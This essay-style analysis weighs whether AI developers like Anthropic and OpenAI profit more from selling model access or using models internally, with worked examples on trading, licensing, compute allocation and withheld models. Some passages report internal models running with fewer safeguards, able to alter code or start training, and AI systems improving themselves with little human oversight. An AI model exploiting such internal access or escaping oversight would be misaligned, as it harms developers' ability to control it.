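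A developer that cannot charge royalties can still sell in other ways. *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) studies a monopolist that sells market information to competing firms and cannot profit from it in any other way. If the buyers compete by choosing quantities, as in the trading example, and competition is intense enough, the seller does best by excluding some of them or by selling everyone a deliberately degraded version. If they compete on price, it does best by selling its best information to all of them, because each buyer's information is worth more when the others have it too. The seller has more reason to restrict supply when each buyer can infer the others' information from their actions.

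García and Sangiorgi (2011) found in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* that a seller of financial information does best by selling either very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or very precise information to a few. An AI developer could similarly offer a general model to everyone and a specialized trading model to one firm or to none. The trading argument is therefore a reason to withhold some abilities, but the developer could continue to sell most access as before.

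Even in trading, a developer can earn more by selling an advantage exclusively to one firm than by using it. Suppose the developer could make $100 million from the advantage, while XTX Markets could make $150 million because it has its own data and systems for buying without moving the market price. A sale at any price between those two figures would leave both companies better off than if the developer traded for itself.

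The size of the industry also limits what a developer could earn from trading. Anthropic's access sales ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. To earn as much from trading, it would have to take a third of the essay's $200 billion, and its trades would narrow the gaps between prices and values. Trading could be a good side business for a frontier developer, but it could hardly support the company.

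### Ten thousand firms with businesses of their own

Unlike a trading signal, most uses of AI keep their value when many customers share them. The developer's problem is then to reach everywhere its AI would be useful.

Suppose ten thousand firms could each gain $1 million a year from a model. If the developer sells the model to all of them and captures 20 percent of the gain, it earns $2 billion a year and the firms keep $8 billion. If it instead keeps the model and runs such businesses itself, it keeps the whole gain wherever it succeeds. But if it can enter only 5 percent of those businesses, it earns 500 times $1 million, or $0.5 billion. It would have to enter 2,000 businesses to match the income from sales, and more to cover the cost of premises, staff and mistakes.

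The developer could also do both. If it entered 500 businesses and sold to the other 9,500 firms, it would earn $2.4 billion, $0.4 billion more than from sales alone. However, some customers would dislike buying from a competitor, and they might switch if rival developers offered good systems. Each customer that left would cost the developer $200,000, so losing 2,000 of the 9,500 would wipe out the extra income.

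The assumption that it could enter only 5 percent of the businesses matters a great deal. One reason to expect a low share is that customers have knowledge that models lack. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, advises them to "buy the commodity capability, own the process intelligence". The commodity part includes access to a model and the software that connects it to other systems. Process intelligence is knowing when a case counts as properly resolved, which of the company's customers get exceptions, when to block a payment and what a deviation in quality means. Much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of longtime employees.

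An AI vendor could learn how each customer's business works, much as a new employee does, but it would have to do so thousands of times. Selling to the customer instead brings an ordinary gain from trade. The developer is better at making models and the customer is better at running its own business, so they produce more together than either could alone. Shopping center landlords lease most of their units to retailers for the same reason, even though they could in principle run the shops themselves.

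A system that learned as fast as Amodei's "country of geniuses" would weaken this argument. It might pick up a company's habits in days, and millions of copies could study thousands of companies at once. The developer might then be able to enter 30 percent of the businesses instead of 5 percent, and would earn $3 billion from using the system itself, against $2 billion from selling it. This is the best reason to expect developers to use their own systems more as AI improves. But entering a business takes more than learning. A new bank needs a license and depositors, and a new drug company needs patients who agree to take part in trials. More intelligence doesn't remove those requirements, although it may help to meet them sooner.

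### Who owns the rest of what is needed

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, David Teece asks why others so often profit from an inventor's work. His main case is the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to build cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing for it than for ordinary equipment, and EMI had no organization to provide them. General Electric and Technicare had one, and they could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on sale. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

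Teece uses the term complementary assets for whatever an invention needs besides the technology itself to earn money, such as training, servicing, factories and sales channels. Generic assets serve many purposes, like the equipment that makes running shoes. With specialized assets, either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention, but not both. Cospecialized assets and inventions depend on each other, as did Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it.

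The inventor's best choice also depends on how easily others can imitate the invention. If patents or secrecy protect it well and the assets it depends on are generic, Teece advises licensing, since many potential partners can supply those assets. If protection is weak and the assets are scarce and specialized, the inventor should own them, or take a minority stake if short of cash. Otherwise the assets' owner can demand most of the profit. But building a specialized asset is pointless if imitators can build it faster and more cheaply.

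A frontier model falls between these cases. Developers such as Anthropic run their best models on computers they control and send customers only the answers. Teece describes a similar arrangement in petrochemicals, where inventors license a process but keep the catalyst's formula secret, so licensees must keep buying the catalyst from them. Analyzing the catalyst's structure doesn't reveal how to make it. A model's answers reveal more, because a rival can train on them. If the forum essay's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, a developer has only brief protection.

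This time limit matters most in industries where the other assets take years to build. A developer could set up a trading desk in months, because brokers, exchange connections and experienced traders are all for hire. But it could not build a drug company with trial sites and a record with regulators before its rivals had a similar model. Teece would probably advise an AI developer in medicine to buy a stake in an existing company or find a partner. He also warns that if the partner holds the scarce asset and can imitate the technology, the inventor may end up having trained a competitor.

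Teece mentions that an inventor can also profit without running the business, by buying assets that the invention will make more valuable before announcing it. If a developer's unreleased model had just made clinical trials much more productive, the developer could buy trial companies at the old price, then sell the model to everyone and profit as the companies rose in value. Own use and access sales reinforce each other in this case, because the assets gain more value when more customers have the model.

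### Ginkgo and Figure

Two companies that worked with OpenAI show where the boundary between developer and customer can fall. Ginkgo Bioworks runs a laboratory in Boston where robots carry out experiments on instructions sent over the internet. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company and Ginkgo connected the laboratory to GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells.

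GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 percent compared with the previous record. It also yielded 27 percent more protein, according to the technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The result covers one protein and one production system, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

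A narrow, well-defined connection between model and laboratory made the division of labor possible. GPT-5 sent its designs in a standard format, a program checked that the robots could carry them out, and the laboratory returned measurements. Neither company had to change its core technology for the other. Peterson (2026) reports in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that Ginkgo now sells a reaction mix based on the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a royalty.

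Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, took the opposite course. It had used OpenAI's models for its robots' speech and vision, and OpenAI was one of its major investors. In February 2025 it ended the partnership so that it could build all of its AI itself. Its founder, Brett Adcock, said that Figure could not outsource AI for the same reason it could not outsource hardware, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025). He added that language models were becoming a commodity and had "quickly become the smallest piece of the puzzle". The hard part was building a model that could control a robot's movements many times a second, and nobody sold one that fitted Figure's machines. OpenAI was rebuilding its own robotics team at the time, so Figure may also have wanted to stop depending on a future competitor.

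Peterson draws the line between them at whether a company can use AI through a defined interface or needs control over its continuing development. When the AI and the product have to change together, week by week, one management can coordinate the work better than two companies with a contract. This favors putting both in the same firm, but that firm could be the customer, as the company Figure shows. The developer then loses the sale and gains no business of its own.

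Integration also ties a company to one developer's model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a merger between an AI developer and a company that adapts its model to a particular use. After the merger, the adapting company pays no license fee, so it puts more effort into adaptation and gains more experience. But it can no longer switch if another developer releases a model that is cheaper to adapt. This is a serious drawback in an industry where the best model changes every few months. A drug company owned by Anthropic would have to use Claude, while its competitors could use whichever model was best for chemistry at the time.

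### Keeping a narrow lead

In July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz made a different case for withholding in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, arguing that the best strategy depends on how far ahead a developer is. One or two developers far ahead of the rest should sell their models at a high markup. When several are nearly tied, none can charge much for a model, and the profit comes from products built on the models. A developer with a narrow lead, which is where he placed OpenAI and Anthropic, may do best to keep its strongest model and build products that rivals cannot match with older technology. He reasons that it will have to compete on products anyway, and keeping the model gives it an advantage from the start.

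Some of what Kantrowitz calls products would still be sales of access to a model. One of his examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose customers pay for a model to do their work. Under his argument, developers would be using their own AI, rather than selling access to it, only when they sold something finished, such as an accounting program the AI wrote. He also concedes that withholding models would probably destroy much of the developers' revenue from metered use, and that Sam Altman had rejected the idea that same week.

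The argument is strongest for software in which most customers choose the best product and then stay with it. A small lead in AI might then win a large and lasting market, even if rivals had an equally good model a year later. The argument is much weaker where several products can coexist. Suppose a rival's model, available at cost, already gives each of the ten thousand firms $900,000 of the possible $1 million. The leader's model is then worth only $100,000 more to each firm. Selling it to all of them would bring in at most $1 billion, while using it in 500 businesses would give the owner an advantage of only $50 million over competitors. The narrow lead reduces the returns from selling and from own use by the same proportion.

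A developer that withholds its best model also has to consider what other developers will do. Arora and Fosfuri showed that technology holders may each find it profitable to license even though all would earn more if nobody did. A sole owner bears all the damage from a new competitor, but when there are two owners, each ignores the part that falls on the other when deciding whether to sell.

The trading example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose two developers, A and B, have the same $100 million advantage and both trade on it. Each can also license it to one outside trader and collect all of that trader's profit.

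| Profits in $ millions | B keeps it in-house | B licenses one trader |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it in-house | A 44, B 44 | A 25, B 50 |
| A licenses one trader | A 50, B 25 | A 32, B 32 |

If B keeps the advantage in-house, A earns $50 million by licensing and $44 million by keeping its own in-house too. If B licenses, A earns $32 million by licensing and $25 million by not licensing. Licensing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore license and earn $32 million each, although each would have earned $44 million if neither had licensed. Even in trading, where the case for own use is strongest, one equal competitor can be enough to lead an owner to license its advantage.

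The result depends on how much of the outside trader's profit the developer can collect. If B does not sell, A gains from licensing only if it collects at least 78 percent, a high share to ask of a customer. But the required share falls as more firms acquire the same advantage. Once ten firms have it, a developer that can collect 20 percent of an eleventh firm's profit gains by selling to it. With five to seven developers near the frontier, as Kantrowitz himself expects, one of them will probably gain by selling. Developers could agree not to sell, and Arora and Fosfuri point out that technology holders have a motive to collude this way, but such an agreement would invite an antitrust case.

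A developer has the most reason to withhold a model when the model excels at AI research. It already has the chips, training software and researchers it needs to use the model. The customers who would gain most from such a model are the developer's direct competitors, and no token price would compensate it for their catching up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews that asked researchers what they expected developers to do with models capable of this work. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One of them thought developers would distill their strongest model into cheaper ones and sell only those, partly because selling the strongest would let others distill it too.

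## Using the strongest models inside the company

Developers currently use their own models most for AI research. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, runs experiments on how to train better models and checks other code for mistakes. No customer pays for this work, so it is own use, but it produces better models, which Anthropic then sells. Whether it supports the strong thesis or only the weak one depends on what developers do with the resulting models.

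### How research gains turn into income

Suppose Claude finds a way to train a model of the same quality with 20 percent less computing. Anthropic could keep the savings, or spend as much as before and get a stronger model. The stronger model might attract more customers or justify a higher price. Anthropic could also use it in another business of its own, such as drug research. Until one of these things happens, the discovery appears in the accounts only as spending on chips and salaries.

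Faster research can also put a developer ahead of its rivals. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs for each new generation of models from six months to four, while a rival still needs six. After two years the developer will have trained six generations and the rival four, and the developer can charge more for its more advanced models. If the rival's own AI helps it just as much, both will have trained six generations and neither can charge extra, so most of the benefit of faster research will go to customers.

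### What the productivity figures measure

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its working software. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

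Lines of code are a poor measure of research. An engineer who solves a problem in 50 lines has often done better work than one who needs 400, and a line count doesn't show whether the problem was worth solving. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have paid for those four years, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years' salary. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

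In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a reliable figure for output per engineer would overstate how much faster the next model arrives. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 days of writing code and 60 days of choosing experiments, waiting for chips to run them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the 40 days shrink to five and the project takes 65 days, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts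 of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

AI may also shorten the other 60 days. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

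In a more relevant test, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an unsolved, open-ended research question in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? It scored their methods from zero, for the weak supervisor alone, to 100 percent, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, which is very cheap for research. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

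The models are still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20 percent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions in both tests.

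Anthropic had a motive to make the figures sound dramatic. It published them about a week after filing confidentially for its share sale, and some observers suspected it of trying to stir up excitement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The November amendment to its prospectus carries more legal weight. In it, the company warned that "we may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Companies use such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong, so "may" commits Anthropic to little. Still, it would be odd to include the warning if AI had only increased the number of lines of code.

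OpenAI has published targets for the same kind of work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Altman's internal goals were to have an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. These job titles are vague, since human interns vary widely in ability. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a more testable forecast in May 2026, when he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

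### How much of the computing goes to research

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Downing's estimate of the cost of serving customers is right, roughly $6 billion or more of that went to research and training.

Only part of this $6 billion paid for Claude to work for Anthropic. During a training run, the chips adjust the parameters of an unfinished model, and many experiments use small models that will never be put to use. Claude works for the company when a finished version writes code or plans an experiment, which can cost little compared with running the experiment. But the whole $6 billion matters to the choice between research and sales, because Anthropic could have used those chips to serve customers.

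Anthropic's spending in the third quarter suggests how scarce chips had become. Its compute bill for July to September was about $9.9 billion (the nine-month total minus the first half), more than for the previous six months together. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. A company with idle chips would not pay that premium. Since most chips can do either job, Anthropic could have bought less of this expensive capacity by cutting its research, so it evidently thought the research was worth the higher price.

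### Serving customers or running experiments

Suppose a developer has signed a contract to rent a block of chips for three months, and owes the $100 million rent however it uses them. Customers would pay $300 million for the work the chips could do. That is $3 of sales per dollar of compute, below Anthropic's average of $5, because additional customers are usually worth less than the average one. Researchers could instead use the chips for experiments that improve the next model. Without those experiments, that model would earn $20 billion of profit during its year on the market.

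If the profit from the next model arrives about a year later and investors want a 15 percent annual return, the experiments must add $345 million to match $300 million today. That is 1.7 percent of the next model's $20 billion profit, so the developer should run the experiments if it expects them to add more than that, and otherwise serve the customers.

This assumes nobody copies the improvement during the model's year on sale. If rivals copy it after *k* months and the extra profit then disappears, the developer keeps only *k*/12 of the gain. Research is the better use when *gP*(*k*/12) is greater than *R*(1 + *i*), where *g* is the percentage gain, *P* the next model's profit, *R* the income from customers today and *i* the return investors want.

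| Months before rivals copy the result | Gain in the next model's profit at which research becomes better |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 20.7% |

A better in-house model can change whether a developer should use its chips for research or to serve customers. Suppose that experiments chosen by people alone would raise the next model's profit by 1 percent, or $200 million, and that the developer would earn more by using the chips to serve customers. If a model that is good at choosing experiments doubles the gain to $400 million, research becomes the better use. But if rivals copy the result after six months, the gain falls back to $200 million and the chips should go to customers again.

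The doubling has to be in how much research progress each hour of chip time produces. Engineers who write eight times as much code don't make the chips any faster. They may think of more experiments worth running, which would make chips even scarcer. Customers will also pay more for a better model, so the $300 million rises. A developer should shift chips toward research only if its model's value for research is growing faster than its value to customers.

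The $20 billion also assumes that the developer keeps up with its rivals. Suppose the rivals are improving their models, and the developer would lose customers and earn only $19 billion if it skipped its experiments. The experiments then protect $1 billion, worth about $870 million today, even though profit never rises above $20 billion. Much of Anthropic's research probably protects profit in this way. But if the developer could match its rivals within three months by copying them, skipping the experiments would cost it only a quarter as much, about $217 million in today's money, so it would do better to copy them and serve customers.

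So the case for research depends heavily on how quickly results spread. The forum essay on AI profits estimated a lead of 6 to 12 months over open-source competitors, and with a lead that long, the required gain is 3.5 percent or less. Other frontier developers may catch up sooner, because they have similar chips and talent and often pursue the same ideas.

### Closing the loop as a business plan

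As Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems design and train their successors with little human work. The chip example suggests why, because the $1 billion at risk there could grow to most of the $20 billion if a rival's models began to improve themselves while Anthropic's still relied on people.

Anthropic thinks it will probably reach a stage where AI does most of the work of building models while people set the direction and judge the results. If AI then took over the whole process, the pace of progress would depend on how much compute was available and how efficiently the systems used it. *When AI builds itself* also says the trend could stall, either because more computing does not produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely.

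The plan is expensive even if it works. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* concluded that faster development requires more compute, and questioned how much of the warning was marketing. The suspicion is fair, but the chips are still needed, and Anthropic's customers have increasingly paid for them. A developer that stopped selling access to concentrate on self-improvement would have to raise the money elsewhere.

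Some start-ups are trying to do this with investors' money alone. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", and that Inherent, which also pursues self-improvement, had raised $50 million. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $650 million would pay for about 20 days of research computing. These companies can win only if they find a much cheaper route to self-improvement, or if their investors keep funding them.

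Anthropic's chief executive also wants laws that would restrain the company's plan to close the loop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A company with that plan could still have reason to support such a limit. If the main danger of going slowly is that customers leave for a faster rival, a limit that every rival obeys removes most of that danger. Anthropic would still lose whatever it might have earned by closing the loop first. A binding speed limit would therefore hurt the strong thesis, which needs a large and lasting lead, much more than it would hurt a company that earns its money by selling access.

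### Models that stay inside

A developer can use a model for its own research and still offer it to customers. In 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their strongest models. The best-known case is Mythos, the most powerful line of Claude models, which Anthropic described in the spring as too powerful for public release. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview first, and the company then gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing. In its first weeks in the program, the model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems. Anthropic later restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners too, while it sold the related Fable models more widely.

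*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be safely released. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, which included whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, but some of what the models have done is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

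Altman had rejected withholding as a business strategy in July, the week Kantrowitz argued for it. The fact that OpenAI had stronger models in November does not show that he was insincere, because every developer needs time to test its next model before customers get it. OpenAI also told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Such a delay becomes withholding when the company has no plan to end it. Altman's statement is still weak evidence about the future, because he gave up nothing by making it and can change his mind.

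An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. This is a good objection to treating internal-only use as a safety measure. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often run models inside the company with fewer safeguards than customers get. Some versions comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or start training runs. This makes them more useful to researchers, but also more dangerous if they pursue goals of their own. Withholding such a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model can still access the developer's computers.

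Six days later, on November 30, Amodei announced limits on Anthropic's internal use as well. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future AI more capable. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

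The 14-day waiting period slows Anthropic little. If it trained a new frontier model every 120 days, the wait would take up about an eighth of the cycle, and its researchers could keep using the previous model during that time. Amodei proposes that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. That would take up half to three-quarters of the same cycle. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

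The training delay is longer, but it may not slow progress much either. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group's response, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is a poor measure of the delay's cost.

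### Four reasons to hold a model back

A developer might hold a model back because it is dangerous, there are too few chips to serve it, rivals would train on its answers, or the developer can earn more by being its only user. These reasons lead to different predictions about who gets access and when the restrictions end.

| Explanation | Who would get access first | What would bring a wider release |
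|---|---|---|
| Safety | Users the developer has vetted, under supervision | Better safeguards |
| Scarce compute | Whoever pays most | More chips, or a version that needs fewer |
| Distillation | Customers that do not train models | A successor, or answers that reveal less |
| Commercial advantage | Nobody who competes with the developer's own business | A rival with an equally good model |

Safety best explains how Anthropic treated Mythos. Project Glasswing gave access to organizations that could repair the flaws the model found. A developer that cared only about money would also have offered it to the many customers who had no interest in security but would have paid well for it. The limits Amodei announced in November also fit this explanation, because they slow Anthropic's own research. A company that kept a model purely for its research value would start using it the day it was ready.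 But the limits are so mild that they show only that the company gives safety some weight.

Scarce compute doesn't explain Anthropic's choice of customers for Mythos, though it is part of the background, given what the company paid for short-term capacity in the third quarter. A seller with too few chips can raise the price until demand falls. Anthropic already does this to some degree, charging two and a half times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5. If chips were the only problem with Mythos, the company could offer it to anyone willing to pay ten times the Opus rate.

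Fried reports that between 5 and 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the company's $33.24 billion in revenue. The figure covers every kind of violation, so the distillers' share could be much smaller. A developer worried about distillation would want to keep its best model away from rival laboratories and from customers it could not identify. It would have little reason to refuse a hospital if it could confirm that the request really came from the hospital.

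Commercial advantage is the hardest motive to establish, because a developer that has it would rather talk about one of the other three. Little sign of it has appeared so far outside AI research, since Anthropic's accounts show no income from businesses of its own. Inside AI research, according to the theory of withholding, developers have a strong reason to keep a model from their competitors, and Kwon and Casper judge the competitive advantages "too valuable to forego". But a developer gains this advantage whatever its motive. If Anthropic keeps a model in-house for safety and its researchers use it after the 14 days, they get the same help as if the company had kept it only for profit.

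Safety concerns could in this way lead developers toward using their models themselves, without anyone planning it. Mills describes one solution in which the strongest models stay within the AI companies, which would offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Customers who directed the model through such a product would still be buying supervised access. If they received only a finished design or program, the developer would have moved to using the model itself, originally because the model was too dangerous to rent out.

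The next year or two should provide better evidence about why developers hold models back. If Anthropic releases its held-back models soon after its filters improve, safety was probably the main reason. If it releases them when a large new data center opens, the main reason was probably a shortage of chips. A release within days of a rival's equally strong model would suggest commercial advantage, although a developer worried about misuse might also release its model then, because holding it back would no longer prevent much harm. The strongest evidence of a commercial motive would be a developer refusing a model to a well-vetted drug company while using that model to develop drugs itself.

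Records of internal use would help more than announcements, especially if they showed how much chip time a held-back model gets and for which projects. California requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law provides no independent way to verify them. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. They could check whether a model that the company considers too dangerous to sell is used mainly for safety tests, for training its successor or for some new line of business.

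## Income from products, finished work and discoveries

An AI developer has several options between selling tokens and selling a medicine. It can build an application on its model, charge only for work that succeeds, own part of a firm that installs AI for others, or collect a royalty on what a customer discovers. Arrangements further down the table generally carry more risk for the developer and more potential gain.

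| Arrangement | Who pays | Who bears the risk of failure | What the developer owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by the token | Businesses whose software calls the model | The customer, who also pays for failed attempts | The model |
| The developer's own application | The people and businesses that use it | Mostly the customer | The model and the application |
| Payment per result | The customer, if the work succeeds | The developer | The model, while the customer keeps the result |
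| Service company | Businesses that want AI installed | The service company's owners | Some or all of the service company |
| License or royalty | The company that sells the product | Mostly the seller, though the developer earns nothing if sales fail | A right to part of the income |
| Equity stake | Customers of the other company | All of that company's shareholders | Part of the other company |
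| The developer's own product | Whoever buys the product | The developer | The product and the rights to it |

Suppose a model finds a compound that has an 8 percent chance of becoming a medicine, and the medicine would earn $5 billion over its lifetime. A developer that charged a drug company by the token might collect $2 million whether or not the compound worked. A royalty of 5 percent of the earnings would be worth $20 million on average, but it would have a 92 percent chance of paying nothing. If the developer owned the compound outright, it would earn $400 million on average, but it would have to pay for the trials.

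The first two rows are access sales and the last is own use. Whether the others count as access sales or own use depends on who decides what the model works on and who owns what it produces. If a customer sets the task and keeps the result, a success fee or a royalty is another way of charging for access.

### Claude Code and Cursor

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, programmers were already using its models through other companies' tools. One was Cursor, a coding application that ran largely on Claude and was among Anthropic's best customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, and together more than 70 percent of it. Claude Code's run rate had reached $2.5 billion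 by February 2026, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile on the investor site inter.capital. That was about 18 percent of Anthropic's total run rate, which was then $14 billion.

An application brings in more per user than the tokens behind it. If a programmer pays Cursor $100 a month and Cursor spends $60 of that on Claude, Anthropic gains $40 a month when the programmer moves to Claude Code at the same price. But Cursor may respond by moving its remaining users to another developer's model, and Anthropic would then lose $60 a month for each of them. In that case, Anthropic's revenue rises only if more than three users move to Claude Code for every two who stay with Cursor.

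Cursor and Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, have started training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an August 2026 article by 龙 on a Chinese financial site that relays reporting by The Information. Anthropic also supplies the design company Canva, and now has an application that competes with Canva's main features. In February 2026, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, because most law firms and banks will still want an outside vendor to check software they rely on.

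Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product. It has cut off companies several times, mainly to keep rival developers from using Claude. In April 2025 it withdrew access from Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. It cut off OpenAI itself that August, and in January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Read literally, the terms would also allow Anthropic to cut off Cursor.

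龙 reports that some investors have warned software companies that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own applications. Safety rules could have a similar effect. Anthropic has deliberately weakened its Fable models at cybersecurity tasks for outside customers, but a developer does not have to weaken the version in its own products. However, applications such as Claude Code also sell access to the technology, so Anthropic would be closing one sales channel and keeping another.

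### Moving up the stack

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, give the fullest argument for why developers are moving into applications. They expect competition to push the price of tokens down to the cost of producing them. If two developers sell equally good tokens that cost $2 per million to serve, and one charges $4, the other can take its customers by charging $3.90. The two keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2 and almost nothing is left to pay for training. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

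In most industries this doesn't happen, because products differ, one seller has lower costs, or customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur argue that these protections are unusually weak for AI models. At least three developers stay near the frontier with similar models and costs, all can serve the whole market, and routing software lets customers switch between them easily. Cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are good enough for a growing share of tasks.

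Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six industries that needed huge investment: railroads, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation. Only cloud computing and chip manufacturing kept high margins. Cloud companies kept theirs by making it hard for customers to leave, and the chip maker TSMC by coming close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur think an AI monopoly is unlikely, so they expect AI developers to copy the cloud companies and the makers of business software.

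Moving "up the stack" means selling something closer to the customer's finished work. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code are one level above the bare model. Next comes software that works inside a company's own records, and at the top are "digital workers" that do a job alongside employees. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first digital worker from a major developer. After two years with a team, a digital worker has built up information about the team's customers, exceptions and unwritten rules. A company that switched to a rival's would have to teach it all of this again, so the original supplier can charge more than the price of tokens. The supplier could also earn some of what companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software.

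This account explains well where developers could find lasting profit, but it is less convincing on how urgently they need to move there. Anthropic earns more than $5 in revenue for each dollar of compute it spends on customers, far more than we would expect in a price war. Narayanan and Kapur would reply that chips are scarce for now and models are still improving quickly, and that margins will shrink when both change. They may be right, but that could take years.

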